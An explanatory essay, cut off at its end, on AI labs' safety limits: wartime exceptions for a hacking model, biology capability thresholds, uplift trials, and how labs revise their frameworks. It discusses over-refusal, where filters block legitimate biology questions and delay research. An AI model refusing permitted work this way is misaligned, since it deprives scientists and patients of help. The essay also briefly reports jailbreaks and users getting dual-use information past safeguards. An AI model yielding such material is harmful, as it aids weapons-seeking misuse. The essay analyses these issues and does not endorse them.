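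Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The same worry applies in the wartime case, because a lab that keeps control of Heron's safeguards can stop an officer from misusing Heron but can also cut off the army's access halfway through an operation. An army has good reason to dislike depending on such a supplier, even if it never intends to break the law.

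The dispute also shows that a state can penalise a lab for keeping a rule, whereas in the earlier example a penalty for breaking the rule helped a lab keep its promise. Anthropic lost more than the contract, since Press Rundown notes that the designation also restricts what defence contractors may use for Pentagon work. Another lab might well have given way.

On 24 February, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its critics noticed the timing. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* the two were unrelated. This is believable, since staff had been discussing such a change for a year and dropping the promise wouldn't have given the department what it wanted. The promise covered which models Anthropic would build and release, but the department wanted to do more with models it already had.

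### Vetted access to hacking models

The US government has also asked for tighter limits, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol at its request. A state can consistently want the public to have less access to a hacking model and its own forces to have more, because an ability is more useful to an army when its enemies lack it. A lab therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is by what the government wants.

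OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted users. Its wider programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives people more capable and more permissive models for defensive work. OpenAI's April plan describes tiers of access based on how much it trusts the user, what the user needs the model for, and how many people the work would protect. Users in higher tiers have more duties, such as proving their identity, making legal declarations, meeting basic security standards, reporting abuse and accepting monitoring. If the risk rises, OpenAI can cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or withdraw access.

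OpenAI said in the plan that it would extend the programme to government defenders at every level, including those with national security missions, and later to democratic allies. Small hospitals and water companies that can't run such models themselves would get help through security firms and other intermediaries. In the plan, OpenAI rejected both releasing such models without restrictions and confining them to a few chosen partners.

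This is a good example for the protected version of Heron to follow. It doesn't settle whether to grant the request to attack, because OpenAI wants the programme to prevent "destructive, disruptive, or malicious cyber activity", and shutting down a missile network is deliberately disruptive. "National security missions" could be stretched to include an attack, but the plan presents them as part of defence. OpenAI would need to make a separate decision about attacks, preferably in writing.

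| Event | Risk limit or usage rule? | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Usage rule | What the military could do with models it already had |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Risk limit | Which models Anthropic would build and release |
| Government asks for limits on GPT-5.6 Sol | Closer to a risk limit | Who could get the model's abilities |
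| Vetted access to GPT-6 Cyber | Mainly a safeguard under a risk limit | Who could get the model's abilities |
| Defensive purpose of Trusted Access for Cyber | Usage rule | What approved users could do |

The distinction matters because a government can be right about one and wrong about the other. The Pentagon's best argument was that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Someone can accept this completely and still think that no customer, however lawful its aims, should get a model that the lab can't protect from theft.

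### Choosing a remedy

A lab could refuse to make an exception for war. This rule is the simplest and the easiest for outsiders to check, and it removes any reason to invent an emergency. But a government facing defeat would probably try to override it, by law or by threats, and people who expect this won't believe the lab will keep to it. If the lab then gave way in secret, there would be no agreed conditions on what the government could do with the model.

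An exception written in advance could set those conditions, but it would need much more detail than Anthropic's 2023 clause. The most important question is who decides whether the emergency is real. Suppose a government makes 100 emergency requests and only 10 are justified. An official who approves 90% of the justified requests and 20% of the others will approve 9 justified requests and 18 unjustified ones. If a second body with the same error rates must also independently approve each request, about 8 justified requests and fewer than 4 unjustified ones will get through.

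The second body is unlikely to be fully independent, since it may rely on the same intelligence. In 2002, the US Congress authorised war against Iraq after receiving reports of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Still, a legislative committee or a court has less reason than a general to want the answer to be yes. The lab should decide separately whether it can protect the model, because that is the part it understands best.

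The exception should also get harder to extend. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should lapse after a couple of months unless the legislature renews them by a growing majority, eventually 80%. A lab could similarly end access after 60 days unless both it and the legislature agree to continue. The government would then have to delete its copy, report any flaws Heron had found in widely used software so the makers could fix them, and tell the public within a fixed time that it had used the exception. The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use, so the reporting duty would not be entirely new.

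The remaining possibility is for the lab to make a separate, restricted copy of Heron for one kind of operation, keep it on isolated machines, and leave the safeguards on every other version unchanged. The lab could promise not to alter the copy during the operation, which would address the fear that persuaded the court in Washington. But it would then give up some of the control that makes trusted access safe. One compromise is a copy that nobody can change but that stops working on a set date. The time limit would be most reliable if the lab kept the weights on its own machines, since a government that held them could probably remove the limit.

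A narrow model is also hard to make, because breaking into a missile network takes largely the same skills as breaking into a bank. Even if the lab trained Heron to attack only one kind of target, a determined user might get it to attack others. The lab must also count the separate model against its development limit. Otherwise it could avoid the limit by renaming a Critical model.

The best arrangement probably combines these remedies. The lab would help with defence under ordinary trusted access, without declaring an emergency. It would supply a version with reduced safeguards only as a separate copy, under an exception with a named authority and an end date. It would make no exception to the development limit, because more training takes too long to meet most real emergencies and leaves behind a model that somebody may steal. This could be the wrong choice in a long war against an enemy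 that was about to build such a model itself. A government that believed it faced this could still ask the legislature for a law compelling the lab, and a legislature is a better place to decide the matter than a private meeting between a minister and a chief executive.

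## What if the same biological capability serves medicine and weapons?

When a biological capability serves both medicine and weapons, a lab can usually do the most good by giving vetted researchers the full version and everyone else a limited one. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this. It is hard to decide how much to withhold from the public because the answer depends on the chance of a very rare disaster. Trials of how much AI helps beginners have found anything from almost no help in a laboratory to a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, so they don't resolve the question.

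### Why one ability serves both

Biologists often have to work with something dangerous to protect people from it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model can't predict from a question about growing a virus how the person will use the answer.

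Software that searches for medicines can also be used to search for poisons. In 2022, researchers at a small drug discovery company described an experiment with software that proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. When they changed it to favour toxicity, it listed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including known nerve agents, though the researchers synthesised none of them.

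A capability threshold applies to both medical and weapons uses because it is based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. For example, OpenAI checks whether a model is near its Critical level for biology partly by asking it to predict which variants of a virus's outer shell will package genetic material properly. Gene therapies use this virus to carry genes into patients' cells, so a model that gets better at designing gene therapies also moves closer to the level at which OpenAI's rules call for a halt.

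Medicine and weapons development rely on only some of the same biological knowledge. Few doctors need to know how to spread an agent through a crowd or get a suspicious order past a company that sells DNA, so an AI lab can refuse such requests without hindering medicine much. The overlap is greatest in the earlier stages of the work, such as growing a virus or working out why an experiment failed.

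### OpenAI's two levels for biology

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The company expects such a model to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can help an expert develop a new threat as grave as smallpox, or if it can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI thinks that a new threat of this severity could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences against it.

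Drug companies would like a model that could invent biological agents or run a laboratory unaided, because both abilities are also useful for finding medicines. Models can already do some of this. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology and software, and that one OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a robot to assemble pieces of DNA. Assembling DNA is a routine step in many laboratories and falls far short of the complete process in OpenAI's definition.

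### The decisions since May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that a coming model might need stricter protection. In May 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic kept the new restrictions on use narrow. It wanted to prevent the model from guiding someone through a long series of weapons tasks, and above all to prevent universal jailbreaks, which reliably bypass the safeguards across a whole series of questions. It did not try to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

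A month later, OpenAI warned that its next models would probably reach High. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), its models would by default give the public general explanations that help an expert, but withhold the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. This seems a sensible line, though a student learning a technique for honest reasons needs those details too. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of safety as saying that the company needed "near perfection". In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

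The most difficult judgement so far came in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treated the model as over its threshold for help with known weapons. It decided that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, which concerns whether a model could replace the few specialists able to design them, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be over that threshold came from a beneficial task. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.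 Six teams is a very small sample, and none worked without the model, so the exercise shows more about the value of specialist knowledge than about the time saved. Still, if a model can make up for a missing specialist in crop protection, it may be able to do the same for a weapons team.

Anthropic therefore released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold. In September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold too, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biology safeguards for the public version. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much this judgement depends on labour-intensive human exercises. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels below the main thresholds, based on which obstacles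 a model removes for a weapon maker. This would be an improvement, because Anthropic already adds safeguards before a model crosses the threshold but has no published rule for when to do so.

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology when it released the model in September 2026. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge, with warning lines based mostly on strong human experts' scores.

| Test | Warning line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
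|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in well-known published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed the threshold on the test of hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper bound. OpenAI may retire that test and the one on unpublished protocols, since both may have become too easy to show differences between models. Of the four tests, the virology test is therefore the clearest sign of High ability. OpenAI accepts that laboratory trials might still change its conclusion.

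Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for Critical capability. It came closest on the gene therapy virus test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, but this was no better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three tests were new, and OpenAI found it difficult to set their thresholds, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### What the uplift trials found

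A small trial of how much Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025. Three larger studies followed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, asked people with a little scientific training to write attack plans.

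| Trial | Participants | Task | Result, AI against internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | About 8 to 10 | Plan how to acquire a weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high | Very few people |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work that models making a virus | 5.2% against 6.6% finished the core tasks | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 |
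| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate | 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in the biology part | Write or revise a plan for a biological attack | No material uplift | Experts judged the plans, and nobody carried them out |

The laboratory trial is the most realistic, but only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results favoured AI. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to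 2.62.

Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Those safeguards were far from near perfect, but most of the models predated the stricter protections, and dual-use information isn't the same as instructions for a weapon.

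Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and existing plans, and the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. They studied four kinds of weapon and found material uplift only for radiological ones. After the developers added safeguards, a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Why a good plan can fail in the laboratory

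Much laboratory skill, such as keeping samples sterile or recognizing unhealthy cells, is hard to put into words. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also made mistakes when recommending DNA fragments and chemicals, and novices couldn't always spot them. Such errors have less effect on a written test, where nobody has to spend weeks building on a wrong answer.

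When a task has many steps, a trial that counts how many people finish can also miss help that matters. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to 8%, which is two and a half times as high. But in two groups of 77 people, about two would finish without AI and six with it, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

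*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their cell-growing task. But when chemists tested Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was more useful to those with more expertise.

The trials seem to show that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help with laboratory work and a lot of help with desk work. Anthropic and OpenAI probably tightened their safeguards before novices could do much harm with the models. This was reasonable, because nobody had the laboratory results until months later, and those results don't rule out a substantial effect. The trials also tested models that are now more than a year old. Robots that follow a model's instructions could reduce the need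 for manual skill.

### What caution costs

Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions on Fable 5 so it could release the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for better filters. When a filter flags a question in Claude's apps, a weaker model takes over, so most users still get an answer. At launch, though, programmers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a quick backlash from AI researchers.

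In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about their test results benefit most. The filter still catches questions across much of virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable models, including the latest, Fable 5.2, for professional biology research or drug development.

Astra's test results give a rough idea of what scientists lose with OpenAI's public model. It refused about 15% of the questions on unpublished protocols, which scientists had based on their own laboratories' procedures, and about 4% of those on well-known published protocols. Neither company appears to have measured how much research its refusals have delayed. That is a serious gap, because the deaths of people waiting for a drug matter as much as deaths in an attack, but nobody can trace them to a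 filter.

### Trusted access for biologists

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen their biology safeguards for some scientists. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. In April 2026, it also introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals its models with looser biology safeguards.

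Vetting is a weak filter when almost everybody is honest. Suppose 100,000 biologists apply and 10 of them intend harm. If the lab rejects 80% of the dangerous applicants and 5% of the others, it keeps out 8 dangerous people and about 5,000 honest ones, and admits the other 2 dangerous people. Dangerous people are then about one-fifth as common in the approved group as among the applicants, but the lab still has to monitor the people it approves. Credentials can also mislead. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before a trial and some experts doubt the finding.

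Access can also be unfair. OpenAI's special programme is only for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which favours large organisations in rich countries. Outbreaks often begin elsewhere, and local scientists may be the first to need help. OpenAI has partly addressed this by opening its Rosalind Biodefense programme to qualified applicants worldwide and paying for their access, but it limits direct government access to the United States and its allies. An AI company could go further by letting universities and public health bodies vouch for small laboratories and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

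### Ten thousand lives a year

Suppose a capability would save 10,000 lives a year if everyone could use it, but would also add a probability *p* each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected number of lives saved each year is:

*10,000 − 10,000,000 × p*

This is positive if *p* is below 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that restricting the capability to vetted researchers keeps 70% of the benefit and removes 90% of the risk. The expected number becomes:

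*7,000 − 1,000,000 × p*

| Added chance of the pandemic per year | Open to everyone | Vetted researchers only | No such model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | **9,000** | 6,900 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | **6,000** | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −90,000 | −3,000 | **0** |

Open access is best if *p* is below 1 in 3,000, and restricted access is best if *p* is between 1 in 3,000 and about 1 in 143. If *p* is higher than that, it is best not to have such a model at all.

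We won't learn from experience which row is correct. The chance of ten years without such a pandemic is 90% if *p* is 1 in 100 and 99.9% if it is 1 in 10,000, so a decade without one is almost no evidence that open access was safe.

Laboratory trials can supply only part of the answer because they can't measure the chance of a catastrophic attack without AI, which depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and how many could already do it. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that AI multiplies the yearly chance of such an attack by 1.4, Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task. If the chance without AI is 1 in 5,000, the model adds 1 in 12,500, and open access is best. If it is 1 in 500, the model adds 1 in 1,250, and restricted access is best.

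The effect of restricted access is also uncertain. It may preserve more than 70% of the benefit if most of the benefit comes from a few vaccine and drug developers, who are fairly easy to identify. But it doesn't protect against theft. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, though Anthropic doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this.

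If half the risk in the example came from theft, restricting customers could remove at most the other half. Vetted access would then be best only when *p* was between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 700. If *p* were higher, the lab should not have the model at all, and its development limit would need to cover that case.

An average also counts one disaster that kills 10 million people the same as 10 million separate deaths, though such a disaster could cripple hospitals and governments. Many people would accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid it. This is a good reason for a lab to start with restricted access when the estimates disagree, since it can widen access later but can't take back what people have already learned.

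### Patches and vaccines

Software makers can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer. Some customers will be slow to install it, as happened before the WannaCry attack, but defenders who get a hacking model early can still repair many systems.

Vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. By then, about 1.5 million people had died by official counts. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which has access to GPT-Rosalind, wants to cut the wait to 100 days. If cases double every week and nothing else slows them, they double once during a seven-day wait for a patch but about 14 times in 100 days, increasing about 16,000-fold.

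These differences justify stricter public limits in biology than in hacking, at least for abilities that could start a pandemic. They also strengthen the case for giving vaccine developers and public health agencies early access, since their defences take much longer to build. A biological attack could do much more harm than a hack, but there are probably far fewer attempts. Criminals attack computers every day, while biological attacks are rare and need materials and a laboratory as well as advice.

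### The precedent of risky pathogen research

Governments faced a similar choice in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The scientists hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out details that would help someone repeat the work, but officials couldn't find a workable way to send the full details only to people with a legitimate need. In 2012 the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full. An AI lab is better placed because it can give different users different answers and withdraw access later.

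Experts' estimates of the risk also differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security expert Thomas Inglesby put the chance of an accidental pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. If specialists disagreed this much about known experiments in known buildings, AI labs are unlikely to agree on the chance that an unknown user will start a pandemic.

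In October 2014, the US government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause first affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them. In 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A project could get funding only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method could answer the same question as well.

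A lab could apply the second condition to trusted access by asking whether a weaker model would be enough before it gives a scientist the strongest one. It could also copy the exemptions, which let useful work continue during a general pause. But labs should avoid a weakness in the American rules, which let the agency that wanted to fund a project decide whether to refer it for the special review. Only a handful of projects ever got one. The rules also covered only federally funded research. In May 2025, a presidential order paused funding for dangerous experiments again and called for a new policy.

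## What stops a lab from moving its own limits?

A lab can move its own limits fairly easily. Its executives decide on or propose the change, a board can object, and outsiders can complain. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but a developer can still loosen its framework if it explains why.

### Who decides at OpenAI

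Under OpenAI's December 2023 framework, a Preparedness team ran the tests, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. "Leadership" meant the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. The leadership could decide without the advisers, who could not "filibuster" (OpenAI, 2023). It also appointed the advisers, for a year at a time, and their chair, who had the final word within the group.

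The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept this structure but weakened several of the checks around it. OpenAI dropped the 2023 rules that the leadership consult the board about the advisers and that the board get a monthly report. It replaced the outside audits of test results promised in 2023 with outside testing, done only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available. It also gave the yearly safety drills a lower priority, preferring to test its safeguards continuously by attacking them. However, staff gained an explicit right to report suspected violations of the framework.

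The board's power to reverse a decision is only useful if directors dare to use it. In November 2023, a month before the company published its first framework, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Mowshowitz was glad that the framework gave the board an option short of firing the chief executive, but asked how anyone could make sure it worked in practice.

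The board has since gained the closest thing OpenAI has to a veto. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards, up to halting a release.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the risk report in advance only if a comparison with rivals played a major part in the decision. For an ordinary release, executives have the final say at both companies unless a board steps in.

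The companies differ more in how they change the rules. At OpenAI, a change to the Preparedness Framework goes through the same process as a release, so the leadership decides. At Anthropic, a change needs the board's approval. Anthropic's arrangement is better, because the people who want to launch a model can't rewrite the rule for it on their own. But in February 2026 the company still dropped its promise to pause.

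Anthropic has also given outsiders a larger role. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Unless the Trust demands one, a full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, another outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

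### Should each body have a veto?

Mowshowitz proposed in 2023 that all four bodies at OpenAI should have to agree to a risky release or to training past a checkpoint. Each would also have a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency until people had time to think. For comparison, he pointed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers warned against launching in cold weather but had no power to prevent it.

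Suppose each of the four bodies would object to half of all dangerous releases and a tenth of safe ones. If one body decides alone, half of the dangerous releases go ahead. If all four have a veto and judge independently, only about 6% do, but about 34% of the safe ones are also blocked. Blocking that many safe releases may be acceptable for models near the Critical level, since the lab can gather more evidence and ask again. For routine releases, it would probably lead the bodies to stop using their vetoes.

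But the bodies at OpenAI would not judge independently, because they all rely largely on the same tests and the leadership appoints the advisers. A veto can also fail, as one did before the Challenger launch. NASA managers said they would not launch against the advice of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the rocket boosters, which gave it something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers and recommended the launch. A veto for OpenAI's advisory group could fail in the same way if its chair gave in to the people who appointed him or her.

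A more limited proposal would keep most of the benefit. The advisory group could delay a release for, say, two weeks, and only the board could end the delay early. Loosening a limit would require the consent of a body that the chief executive doesn't appoint. Executives would still make ordinary decisions themselves.

### How the limits have moved

The table lists the main revisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta's first framework for comparison.

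| Policy and date | Main change | Effect | Nearby launch | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Autonomy threshold becomes a prompt for more tests; new threshold for AI research | Mixed | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | A year's experience showed a need for flexibility |
| Meta, 3 February 2025 | First framework | Stricter | Llama 4, two months later | To meet a commitment made in Seoul |
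| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels; an approach to deceptive models | Mostly stricter | Gemini 2.0 Pro, the next day | Work with outside experts |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
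| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | No score after safeguards; persuasion removed | Mostly looser | o3 and o4-mini, the next day | Stronger models need more planning, and faster releases need automated tests |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse than theft |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; reviews of some internal use | Stricter | Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks later | New research on the risks |
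| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause | Looser | Claude Mythos Preview opened to staff the same day | One company can't contain the risk alone |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | Claude Mythos 5, the next month | To follow the real danger more closely |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff must see full risk reports | Looser | Claude Mythos 5.1, in September | The threshold was hard to define; some details are too sensitive to share widely |

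Half of these changes came within about a week of a launch or, in one case, of a model's first wide use by staff. This timing is weak evidence that the launches prompted the changes, because the labs release models so often. If a lab launches something every six weeks, a day picked at random has about a one in three chance of falling within a week of a launch.

If a lab's old limits would have blocked a model, that is better evidence that the lab changed them to release it than the timing of the change. OpenAI's 2025 revision came a day before o3, but the old rules would probably have allowed the release too, because OpenAI rated o3 below High in every category it still tracked. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

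Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is harder to defend. It narrowed a security standard eight days before Anthropic applied that standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that its main weapons scenario involved many people using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This is reasonable, but an insider who put the weights online would also give many people an unprotected model. The explanation also doesn't cover why Anthropic made the change so late.

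In its May 2026 revision, Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons. Shortly afterward, it judged that Mythos 5 was below that threshold, though with less confidence than for earlier models. The changelog doesn't make clear whether the new wording is easier or harder to meet. None of this proves a bad motive, but a waiting period before the change took effect would have kept Mythos 5 under the old wording.

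### Do labs keep the limits they publish?

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own review, in October 2024, of its first year under the policy. Besides weak elicitation in some of its tests, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced its tests of autonomy without formally changing the policy, and failed to design the tests in one area to show the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic thought these lapses had posed minimal risk. It fixed some of them by loosening the rule, for example by allowing more time between rounds of tests. Those changes may have been sensible, but a company can always appear to comply with its policy by rewriting the rules it breaks.

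Outside researchers mostly have to rely on what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would also get a zero.

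Twelve safety frameworks scored between 8% and 35% when assessed against 65 risk management criteria. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. These scores measure the quality of the written policies, and a company with a low-scoring policy might still follow it faithfully.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance analysis to study what a policy guarantees. Designers developed the method to study what an object makes easy or hard to do. Applied to a policy, it sorts each passage by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. They then compared the framework with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

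They found that the framework asks OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks, encourages it to deploy models below the High level, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. The last finding is the most important, since the leadership can accept any remaining risk unless the board intervenes. The first criticism is weaker because OpenAI meant the framework only for the most severe harms. Still, a policy that guarantees nothing can affect what a company does, as OpenAI's delay of Astra suggests.

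The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes a broader scorecard called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI. The grades depend heavily on the panel's judgement, and they predate all the 2026 revisions in the table.

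These studies provide little evidence about whether a lab would obey its limit if doing so were expensive. To find out, someone with access inside the company would have to compare the internal test results, the advisers' recommendation and the final decision for each model.

### From Seoul to binding law

The rules now in force grew out of a voluntary agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

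The Seoul commitments cover limits on both deploying and developing models, but each company chooses where to set its limits, and nobody can punish a company that ignores them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing its safety information at the time. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, but they include no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken them.

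#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

Signatories to the code must define their own risk tiers, explain which risks they would accept, and allow a safety margin. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under those criteria. This makes the code the closest current rule to a legal duty to set limits on both development and deployment. Signatories must also record why they changed their framework and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

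The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers began only on 2 August 2026, so regulators have had little time to build a case. The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, but it would still find it hard to prove that a company was wrong to judge its own risks acceptable.

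#### California

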